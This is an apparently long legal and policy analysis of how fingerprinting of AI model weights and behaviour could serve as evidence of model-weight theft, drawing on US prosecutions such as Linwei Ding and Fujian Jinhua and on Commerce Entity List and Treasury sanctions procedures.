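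A likelihood ratio compares two particular explanations. A DNA profile that would be extremely rare in a stranger is much more likely to occur in the suspect's brother, and SWGDAM notes that the expected rate of chance matches changes if the alternative is an untested sibling. AI models can also be related, for example when two are built on the same published weights or when one is the other's teacher. A ratio calculated only against independently trained models does not account for related ones.

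### Other explanations of a true match

Even a correct match may have an innocent explanation, most obviously a licence. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released a programming model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reports that a developer discovered this within hours by intercepting a request that contained the original model's name. Cursor's later *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the company trained Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code.

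Composer 2 derives from Kimi K2.5, so an accurate weight test should find a match. But Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through "an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might have broken the licence's rules on giving credit, a much smaller matter than theft. An observer who had only the match and Cursor's silence to go on could easily have suspected theft. Zhang and colleagues recommend reading Stemma scores alongside licensing and development records for this kind of reason.

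A match can also come from a shared ancestor, so investigators need to compare both models with the published ones they might have started from. If the suspect model resembles the American model much more closely than a common ancestor would explain, copying becomes more plausible. The American developer can rule out a shared ancestor if its records show that it trained its model from random starting weights.

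Or someone else may have leaked the weights. A company running a descendant of the leaked miqu-1-70b, for example, may never have had any contact with Mistral or the leaker. The company might still be breaking the law by using the model, but a government that accused it of hacking Mistral would be wrong.

The match would also be the same if a company had bought its copy from the actual thief, whether it knew the model was stolen or a broker had told it the model was legitimate. It would be the same if a state had stolen the weights and handed them to a favoured company.

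Behavioural evidence is open to more explanations. The suspect's developer may have distilled the victim's model, or it may have unintentionally trained on other models' answers in ordinary web pages. Either can even lead a model to name the wrong developer as its own. *Just Ask* (2026) found this error in 11 of 41 models (26.8 per cent), including models from American companies, and suggested training data as the reason.

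An earlier paper, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), examines whether such confusion comes from reusing another model or from hallucination, a model's tendency to produce false statements. It suggests that hallucination is the more likely cause when two models with different architectures and training data show the same confusion. A model that calls itself Claude, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 has done, may have been trained on Claude's answers, but the name is very poor evidence that anyone copied Claude's weights.

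### Evidence of the theft and the thief

To show that somebody stole the weights, investigators would normally start with the victim's records. An access log may record which account opened the model files, and a network log may record a large transfer to an unfamiliar server soon afterwards. The size of the files makes such a transfer easier to notice. A model with a trillion parameters, such as Kimi K2.5, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. But a thief could send it in small pieces over several months, and an employee could avoid the network by carrying it out on a drive.

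Intruders often encrypt data before sending it out, so the logs may show how much left the network but not what it was. The transfer shows that someone took a large file, and a later fingerprint match makes it much more likely that the file contained the weights. The two pieces of evidence strengthen each other, especially if the suspect model appeared after the transfer.

A developer can narrow the search further by marking each internal copy differently. Suppose it has 20 copies in its own and its partners' data centres, and trains each one to give a different secret answer to the same secret prompt. If the suspect model gives copy 14's answer, investigators can concentrate on the people and machines with access to that copy. The developer could also put the hidden units of each copy in a different order. A thief could erase that mark by shuffling the units again, though this would not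 remove a secret answer. A thief with two copies could compare or blend them to weaken either kind of mark.

Such a mark identifies a copy but not the person who took it. An outsider may have hacked the data centre that held copy 14, or an employee there may have taken it. Mensch's statement on the Mistral case, as quoted by VentureBeat, does not say whether each customer's copy had a different watermark.

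Differences between versions can also help. If the suspect model matches an unreleased March version much better than the April one, the thief probably took the March version. Investigators then know the earliest date the theft could have happened and which logs to search first.

Investigators can examine the software and servers used in a break-in to identify the intruder. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, explain that attackers often reuse both to save effort. Investigators were reasonably certain that the same people had written Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important components that few others could have obtained. Code that every hacker uses is weak evidence of who used it. In Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, while rare code has a high one.

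Rented servers may also lead investigators to registration records or payments. Other clues, such as the attackers' working hours or the language settings on their computers, are easier to fake. Investigators still use them, but mainly to check a theory they already have.

Witnesses can settle questions that can't be settled from computer records. An employee may admit to copying the files, or a former engineer at the accused company may describe how the weights arrived and who knew about them. Rid and Buchanan advise taking the possibility of an insider more seriously when an attack required proprietary knowledge that outsiders could not easily get. A theft would fit that description if the thief went straight to an unreleased model and knew how to run it.

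### From the thief to the state

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels: technical (how the intruders got in), operational (what kind of operation it was) and strategic (who was responsible and why). Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because a file can show how someone entered a network but rarely why.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the uncertainty can add up. Suppose that the suspect model derives from the victim's with probability 0.999. If it does, the probability that someone took the weights without permission is 0.9. If someone did, the probability that the accused company was the thief is 0.8, and if it was, the probability that the state directed the theft is 0.7. The probability that the whole accusation is true is

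0.999 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

The accusation is about as likely to be wrong as right, even though the technical finding is almost certain. A perfect fingerprint would raise the probability that the accusation is right only from 0.503 to 0.504.

This multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true. In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed a robbery conviction after a prosecutor had multiplied probabilities without accounting for how they depended on one another. The calculation also has to match the accusation. If the government claims only that the state obtained the weights somehow, it need not prove that this particular company stole them.

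New evidence can raise the later probabilities. Suppose the odds that the state directed the theft start at 7 to 3. An intelligence agency then intercepts a message in which an official asks the company how the operation is going, and analysts judge such a message ten times as probable if the state directed the theft than if it did not. The odds rise to 70 to 3, or about 96 per cent, and the probability of the whole accusation rises to about 0.69. The message might raise that probability further, because it would also be evidence that there was a theft and that the company carried it out.

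A second source adds the full weight of its likelihood ratio only if it is independent of the first. If two allied agencies report the same thing because they rely on the same informant, investigators have only one piece of evidence. The paediatrician in the Clark case made a similar error by squaring a chance of about 1 in 8,500 to get the figure of 1 in 73 million, as if two deaths in the same family could not have a common cause.

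Rid and Buchanan argue that having a wide range of sources, which intelligence officers call a wide "aperture", matters most when investigators are trying to identify the state behind an attack. Their main example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American defence, energy and space agencies that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and even old overhead photographs of suspected buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. The combined evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

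A named individual can connect an intrusion with an organisation. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, traced the online name "cpyy" through registration records to a man called Chen Ping. Photographs in Chen's online album, some in a folder named "office", showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which Hartley identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several kinds of source support the same conclusion, although they report that other security companies are more sceptical of research into online identities. In a model theft, investigators could look for similar links between the people who handled the stolen weights and a government office.

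Investigators would also need to avoid assuming that a state ordered the theft. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace a cyber attack to Shia activists in Saudi Arabia and conclude, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. American investigators who found stolen weights at a Chinese company might similarly conclude that Beijing ordered the theft. But the company might have acted for profit, or officials might have known and done nothing. Evidence that officials ordered or paid for the operation, or received the weights, would help to distinguish these possibilities, though how much involvement makes a state responsible is a legal question.

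Rid and Buchanan doubt that any technical routine can calculate attribution, and warn that mathematical formality can hide a lack of insight. This is a fair objection to publishing a figure like 0.50 as if somebody had measured it. Writing out the separate claims is still useful, because it shows which rest on evidence and which on assumption. For important cases, Rid and Buchanan suggest asking a second team to repeat the whole process.

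According to Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, states have become better at attributing cyber operations. They also have sources that companies lack. An AI developer can run a fingerprint test and search its own logs, but it cannot intercept a foreign official's calls. Evidence about a foreign state's role in a theft will therefore often come from intelligence agencies, which may be unwilling to reveal how they got it.

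## Criminal indictments of state hackers

Prosecutors who charge a foreign hacker may have to prove their case in open court, where defence lawyers can question every witness, so a trial would be the hardest test of model fingerprint evidence. However, most of the state hackers the United States has charged have stayed abroad, and the evidence against them has gone no further than a grand jury.

### The crimes that fit a theft of weights

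Economic espionage, under section 1831 of the federal criminal code, is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. An instrumentality is any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A state-owned AI laboratory would qualify, but a private start-up that hopes to win government customers probably would not.

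Prosecutors don't have to show that a foreign government took part in a theft to prove espionage under Section 1831. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, argued before his trial that he couldn't be charged with espionage because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this because the statute contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. A thief who acts alone to help Beijing can therefore be guilty under Section 1831, even without the evidence needed to publicly accuse a state of ordering the theft.

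Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, does not require a foreign state's involvement. The thief must intend the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and must know or intend that the theft will injure the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2012) gives a maximum prison term of 10 years, against 15 for economic espionage. Under both statutes, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the secrecy must give it economic value. Model weights should meet that definition if they are closely guarded, but they cannot once the company has published them.

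The most relevant part of Section 1030, the computer intrusion law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The information need not be a trade secret, and it doesn't matter who benefits. This makes it the simplest charge against an outsider, but it often fails against an insider, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who misuse access they legitimately have do not violate this law. An engineer whose job includes opening a model's weights, and who copies them for a rival, has probably committed trade secret theft but not computer intrusion.

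| What prosecutors must prove | Section | What a match between weights adds |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant took, copied, received or possessed the secret | 1831, 1832 | Strong evidence that whoever holds the suspect model has a copy, but little about who took it |
| The defendant knew that he had no right to it | 1831, 1832 | Very little |
| The weights were a trade secret | 1831, 1832 | Some evidence of value if a rival used them, nothing about how well the owner guarded them |
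| The defendant meant someone else to profit at the owner's expense | 1832 | Useful evidence if the defendant's company sells a service based on the copy |
| The defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit | 1831 | Nothing by itself |
| The defendant accessed a computer without authorisation | 1030 | Evidence of what the intruder obtained, not of how |

A fingerprint would help most against the people who end up with the copy. The economic espionage statute (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Economic espionage*, 2021) also applies to anyone who receives or buys a trade secret knowing that it was stolen. Section 1832 has a similar provision. If the head of a Chinese AI company runs a model that matches a secret American one, the match is strong evidence of possession. Prosecutors would still need messages or witnesses to show that he knew where the weights came from.

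In a distillation case, prosecutors would have no matching weights to present as evidence, so they would have to rely on account and payment records. They would also need a legal theory that fits, such as fraud in opening the accounts.

### From the grand jury to the trial

A federal grand jury has 16 to 23 members, who meet in secret and normally hear only the prosecution's side. To indict, at least 12 must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis to believe that the person committed the crime. Most rules of evidence do not apply, so an FBI agent could summarise what a model fingerprint expert had told her, and no defence lawyer would be there to ask about false positives.

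At trial, the jury must unanimously find that prosecutors have proved every element beyond reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, lists as the first element that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Strong proof of one element cannot make up for weak proof of another, so even a perfect fingerprint match would not by itself prove intent or knowledge.

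An accusation with an even chance of being true might satisfy a grand jury, because probable cause does not require better-than-even odds, but it should end in acquittal at trial. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring charges only if they expect their admissible evidence to be enough to convict. When the defendant stays in China, there is no trial to test that expectation.

The Pangang case shows that an indictment may not lead to a conviction even when it reaches trial. In 2012 prosecutors charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries over the theft of DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Sidley describes the case as the first economic espionage case against an enterprise owned by the Chinese government. The companies argued for years that they had not been properly served with the summonses and that they had sovereign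 immunity. The government overcame those objections, and the trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later prosecutors dropped the charges without explanation and cannot bring them again.

The case set a precedent that could matter for AI. The appeal court held that the Pangang companies had not shown they were immune, in part because the Chinese state did not directly own a majority of them. The espionage statute defines an instrumentality more broadly than the immunity statute does, so a state-backed AI company could count as an instrumentality in an espionage case and still have to stand trial. Prosecutors could still lose at trial, as they had in 2024, when a judge acquitted the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua.

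### Getting a fingerprint expert before a jury

Before an expert testifies, the judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether the jury should hear the testimony at all. The side that calls the expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
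- the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

The words "more likely than not" date from 2023. Judge Jesse Furman (2026) recounts in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had previously let doubtful experts testify and left the jury to decide how much weight to give their testimony.

Courts judge whether a method is reliable by drawing on factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. These factors are guides, so a court can admit evidence from a method that fails one of them.

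The permutation test should do well on error rate, because its p-value follows mathematically from assumptions about the victim's training, and the victim's engineers can testify that those assumptions are true. The defence would probably focus on how the examiner applied the test, especially if a difference in architecture had ruled out the exact version.

Behavioural tests are easier to challenge. If prosecutors relied on Stemma, the multiple-choice test, a competent defence lawyer would cite its researchers' warning against using the score alone and ask whether its error rate holds for models outside their benchmark. If the government had already accused the defendant's company of distillation, the judge should also ask for an error rate for student models.

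The lack of standards may be the biggest gap. DNA laboratories have accreditation, proficiency tests and written guidance on how to report a match. Comparing AI models is a young field that seems to have nothing similar. An examiner could partly compensate by writing down the test, the threshold and the control models before opening the suspect's files, and by having a second laboratory repeat the work.

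Rule 704(b) forbids an expert in a criminal trial from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires. A fingerprint expert could not testify, for example, that the defendant knew the weights were stolen. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited prosecutors' ability to call a substitute expert who relies on an absent analyst's findings. The person who ran the test should therefore expect to testify, which is awkward if that person works for an intelligence agency.

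### Authenticating files and protecting secrets

Prosecutors must also give enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the files the expert compared are what prosecutors say they are, which is a fairly low standard. For digital files, they usually use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one number. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy's hash matches the original's, usually without having to testify in court.

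Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not where either came from. If the suspect company has published its weights, an investigator can testify about downloading them on a particular day. The victim needs records showing that its own file existed before the suspect model appeared, ideally a hash it gave to a third party at the time. If an informant supplied the suspect file, the informant may have to testify.

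The defence will want its own expert to repeat the comparison, and that expert will need access to the victim's secret weights. Section 1835 of the criminal code lets the judge issue orders to protect trade secrets during a prosecution, which could include requiring the expert to work on an isolated computer at the victim's office. Even with such protections, a company whose model has just been stolen may be reluctant to give the defence access to it.

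The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs the handling of government secrets in criminal cases. Prosecutors can ask the judge to let them give the defence a summary of a classified document, or an admission of the facts it would prove. At trial, the judge may accept such a substitute if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence as the document itself would. If no substitute meets that standard and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can exclude testimony or dismiss particular charges or the whole indictment.

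The act therefore offers little help to prosecutors who want the jury to trust a secret fingerprint test. Without knowing how the test works, the defence could not challenge its error rate, and the judge could hardly find it reliable under Rule 702. Prosecutors would do better to use the secret method only to find the suspect model, then have an outside expert run a published test on a copy that anybody can download. If the only copy came from an intelligence agency's break-in at a foreign data centre, they may have to choose between revealing the break-in and dropping the evidence.

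### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already applies to experts who use AI tools, but the law is less clear when someone presents a machine's conclusion without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces an abstract in which Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. In a case about stolen model weights, an FBI agent with no training in statistics might similarly testify that a program had reported a match.

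The proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to such evidence. The federal advisory committee that drafted it took public comments from August 2025 to February 2026, and many respondents thought its term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee decided not to proceed for now. Furman's report contains a new draft limited to artificial intelligence. Under that draft, the party offering the evidence would have to notify the other side in advance and would ordinarily have to call an expert.

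Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needs the rule, and Law360's later *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Delaying or dropping the rule should make little difference to a serious fingerprint case, since prosecutors would want an expert to explain the test anyway.

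### What earlier indictments rested on

The best-known American indictments of Chinese state hackers relied on ordinary investigative evidence, such as servers, email accounts, messages and links between people and organisations. In May 2014 prosecutors charged five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with hacking American companies and a trade union. The prosecutors described the deceptive emails the officers sent and the internet domains they controlled, and showed that the officers were active mostly during Shanghai working hours.

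Of the 31 counts, 29 concerned hacking or identity theft, and only one was for economic espionage. Prosecutors pointed to the timing to show who stood to benefit. They alleged that one officer took designs for power-plant pipes from Westinghouse while the company was building plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. They also alleged that a state-owned company had hired the unit to build a database of commercial intelligence.

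In later cases, prosecutors often avoided the espionage statute. In December 2018 they charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom they described as members of APT10, with conspiring to commit computer intrusion and wire fraud, and with identity theft. (APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", is a label security companies give to organised hacking groups.) The indictment linked the two men to the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. None of the charges required proof of a foreign beneficiary, so prosecutors could accuse the Chinese state without having to prove its role at trial.

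The APT40 indictment of July 2021 included a charge of conspiracy to commit economic espionage and set out evidence to support it. Three of the four defendants were alleged officers of the Hainan branch of China's Ministry of State Security. According to prosecutors, they ran their hackers through a front company, and staff at a local university helped manage its payroll. Allied governments issued statements alongside the APT10 and APT40 charges.

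In March 2025 prosecutors charged two police officers and eight employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They alleged that i-Soon billed the Chinese authorities roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It allegedly did some of this work on government orders, but also stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a government buyer. On the same day, prosecutors announced charges against Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, whom they linked to APT27 and accused of hacking for profit and selling what they stole.

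This kind of market would complicate a case about stolen weights, because a contractor could take a model and find a government customer months later. Whether he had committed economic espionage would depend on what he intended or knew when he took the model.

### The trial of Linwei Ding

Unlike the state hackers, Ding lived in California, so prosecutors had to present their evidence to a jury. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he copied text from Google's internal files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google found the uploads in its network logs. FBI agents with a search warrant then found more than 1,000 confidential files in the account.

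Other evidence suggested Ding knew he was doing wrong. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. Ding had signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A document from Zhisuan, his Shanghai start-up, described the company's experience with Google's computing platform and its plan to "replicate and upgrade it".

The defence argued that the files were not trade secrets because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). A technical expert for the defence testified that no one could replicate Google's technology from the documents. The jurors deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on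 all 14 counts.

The seven espionage convictions were overturned. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria said at a hearing that prosecutors had proved a theft between May 2022 and April 2023, but that their evidence of Ding's interest in working with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023. He found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what Ding did in the autumn. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files again in December 2023, but the judge replied that they had not presented this to the jury as a separate theft.

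On 20 August 2026 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but let the theft convictions stand. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to any official. He said the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding intended to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing.

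Ding took documents about chips and software, so there was no model to fingerprint. If he had taken the weights of a Google model and Zhisuan had then released a model that matched them, the match would have been strong evidence against the claim that he never used what he took. It would also have undermined the argument that the material had little value to competitors, and might have led to a longer sentence, since federal sentencing guidelines take the victim's loss into account.

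Prosecutors did not need a model fingerprint match to prove theft, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is a crime even if the thief never uses it. A match would not have saved the espionage convictions either. It could have shown, for example, that a private start-up used Google's weights in 2024, but not whom Ding meant to benefit in April 2023. If the copy had turned up at a state-controlled laboratory, prosecutors could have considered new charges over the transfer, based on what Ding knew at the time.

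### Do indictments achieve anything if nobody is arrested?

None of the 2014, APT10 or APT40 defendants is known to have appeared in an American court. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued that years of charges had not stopped Chinese theft or brought consequences in proportion to it. They also argued that announcing repeated thefts when so little happened to the thieves could make the United States look weak.

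In *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer argue that charges can also disrupt an operation by exposing it, help companies recognise the attackers' methods, support later sanctions and show which kinds of spying the United States considers unacceptable. Charges can make travel unsafe for the accused, who are occasionally arrested. Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain aircraft engine secrets, and an American jury convicted him on economic espionage charges in 2021.

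The evidence on whether indictments deter state hackers is ambiguous. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by China-based groups had been falling since mid-2014, shortly after the charges against the five officers. In September 2015 the Chinese and American governments also agreed not to steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. But FireEye said China's military reforms might also explain the decline, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

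Goldsmith and Williams argue persuasively that indictments alone do not stop a determined state. Hinck and Maurer rightly note that indictments also serve other purposes, but aims such as signalling disapproval are so easy to meet that almost any indictment could count as a success. The argument for charges is stronger when they have verifiable effects, such as an arrest, a cancelled contract or a company finding the same intruders in its own network.

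A fingerprint would make an indictment more informative, but publishing the details might help other thieves defeat the test. If the defendants never came to court, no judge would examine the method and no defence expert would repeat it. To help convince outsiders, prosecutors could ask an independent laboratory to check the result before announcing the charges.

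## Commerce Entity List restrictions and Treasury sanctions

The Commerce Department and the Treasury can punish a company in China without arresting anyone or convincing a jury. Officials decide on the basis of a written file, which can include hearsay and classified intelligence, and they need much less than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A fingerprint report is therefore easier to use than in a criminal trial, but an accused company also has fewer chances to show that the report is flawed.

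### How Commerce lists a company

The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, sets out the committee's membership in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*: representatives of the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs the committee, and a majority vote is enough to add a company.

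The committee applies the test in section 744.11 of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025) restates. There must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a company has been or is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Officials need facts about the particular company, so general distrust of Chinese AI developers would not be enough. But the regulation sets no minimum probability, and the committee can act on a significant risk alone, before the company has done anything wrong.

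In November 2026, Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over its dealings in Nvidia chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, and points out that Commerce did not claim that they had done so.

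When Commerce introduced the test in a rule published in the Federal Register (2008), it said that a company's activities could count even if they involved no goods or technology under American export control. Commerce could therefore list a company for stealing weights from an American server, or for distilling an American model through fake accounts, without deciding whether either act was a crime.

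Nobody may send a company on the Entity List the items named in its entry without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies this rule to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country. The entries for Megaspeed and the other six cover everything subject to the export regulations, and Commerce will presume that it should refuse a licence.

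Adding a company to the Entity List does not freeze its bank accounts or stop Americans from downloading models it has published. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have trained models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres and through cloud providers, which a listing alone does not stop. Some technology companies have also set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Commerce wrote a rule to cover subsidiaries that are at least half owned by listed companies, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

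### Removal and court review

A listed company can ask the committee in writing to remove it. Removal requires a unanimous vote, while three votes are enough to add a company to the list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for requesting removal or modification*, the decision on the request is the department's final decision.

A company that believed a fingerprint test had wrongly implicated it could send the committee its training logs and checkpoints, as Upstage shared its own with critics in Korea. But the company might not know what to rebut, because Commerce normally publishes only a sentence or two of reasons and the company has no general right to see the file behind them.

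Companies on the Entity List have little recourse in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Entity List decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which judges normally use to decide whether an agency had enough evidence and explained itself properly. A company can still argue that Commerce plainly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, though foreign companies with little presence in the United States have trouble claiming constitutional rights.

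After Commerce listed Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, in 2020 over alleged forced labour, the company argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 did not allow listings for human rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeal court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. A company that challenged its listing as a false positive would have a weaker case, because it would be disputing the evidence rather than the department's powers.

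### Fujian Jinhua: listed, then acquitted

Commerce added Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, to the Entity List in October 2018. The American chipmaker Micron had accused Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, of obtaining Micron's designs through engineers who had left its Taiwanese subsidiary for UMC. Commerce's broader stated reason was that Jinhua was about to mass-produce memory chips, probably using technology of American origin, and that this threatened the long-term survival of American companies that supply the armed forces.

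Within days of the listing, American suppliers withdrew the engineers who were installing equipment at Jinhua's factory, and UMC suspended its work on the project. The Justice Department unsealed an indictment of both companies that week, but the verdict on Jinhua came more than five years later. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved that it had misappropriated Micron's secrets.

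Jinhua stayed on the Entity List after its acquittal. The two decisions are consistent because they applied different tests. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jinhua took part in the theft. Commerce needed only reasonable cause to believe that Jinhua's factory posed a risk to American security, which could be true even if UMC's engineers were the only thieves. A 60 per cent likelihood that Jinhua had knowingly used stolen designs would justify both a listing and an acquittal.

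The Entity List process is convenient for the government but hard on an innocent company. Jinhua suffered most of the punishment before anyone had tested the evidence, and its acquittal gave it no right to be removed from the list.

A fingerprint could have strengthened the weakest part of Jinhua's listing, the claim about where its technology came from. Commerce said only that the technology was likely of American origin. If Jinhua had made AI models instead of chips, and had published one whose weights matched a secret American model, Commerce could have cited a measurement that others could repeat.

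### Zhipu: listed for helping the military

Commerce added the AI developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, to the Entity List in January 2025 because, according to Just Security's summary, the company's AI development advanced China's military modernisation. Commerce did not accuse Zhipu of stealing model weights or of distillation.

The case for adding Zhipu to the Entity List depended on evidence about its work and customers, so comparing its models with American ones would have added nothing. An examiner might have been able to show that software in a Chinese military system derived from a Zhipu model, but this would not show that Zhipu had helped the army, because anyone can build on a model once its developer publishes the weights.

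Nearly two years after the listing, Zhipu is still releasing large models. In November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-parameter model, and it was working on another with about 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An unnamed source told the newspaper that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the larger model. The listing had not stopped Zhipu from sending questions to American models. The joint advisory from American security agencies in September 2026 names it, as Z.AI, among the companies accused of distillation.

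### What belongs in a listing file

A match from the permutation test on weights would easily count as a specific and articulable fact. The committee would still need a reason to think that the company's possession of the model was contrary to American interests. Network logs showing a break-in, or managers' messages about where the weights came from, would provide one. If the model had leaked to the public first, the company might only have downloaded it, and Commerce would have to rely on some other risk, such as military use.

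A behavioural match is riskier to rely on. If it came from screening hundreds of models, it could justify a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for cutting a company off from its suppliers. The committee should at least see the test's false positive rate, the number of models investigators screened, and an explanation of why the match does not come from distillation or a shared ancestor.

In a distillation case, Commerce would draw its evidence from account registrations, payments, IP addresses and the pattern of questions sent to the model. American developers already hold most of these records, which may be why Just Security describes the evidence from February 2026 as strong enough for an Entity List designation.

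### Treasury sanctions under Executive Order 13694

Blocking sanctions harm a target more than placement on the Entity List does. They also extend automatically to any company in which blocked parties own half or more, so a new subsidiary is less useful for evading them.

President Obama signed Executive Order 13694 in 2015 to punish foreign hackers, and later presidents amended it. The order lets the Treasury designate people and companies responsible for hacking that takes trade secrets, economic resources or certain personal and financial information on a significant scale for commercial advantage. The Treasury can also designate a company outside the United States for receiving or using trade secrets that others stole by hacking, if it knows they were stolen. In both cases, the theft must have contributed to a significant threat to American security, foreign policy or economic health,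 or be reasonably likely to do so.

The provision on receiving and using secrets suits fingerprint evidence well, because a weight match is strong evidence that a company is using the stolen model, whoever took it. But the order covers only theft by "cyber-enabled means", so officials would also need to know how the weights were stolen. The order might not cover an employee who carried them out on a drive.

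The Treasury needs only "reason to believe" that a target meets the criteria for sanctions, a standard close to the probable cause that a grand jury requires. It can rely on intelligence reports, news articles and hearsay. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in 2003 when it upheld the designation of the Holy Land Foundation, a charity accused of funding Hamas. A designated company can petition the Treasury for removal by disputing the facts or changing its conduct, for example by replacing the managers responsible.

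A company under Treasury sanctions can also sue and, unlike a company on the Entity List, have a judge review the evidence. The judge looks at the record the Treasury had when it made its decision and considers whether the decision was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence. This test is lenient because the judge does not decide afresh whether the company did what it is accused of. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 statute behind most American sanctions, allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge alone.

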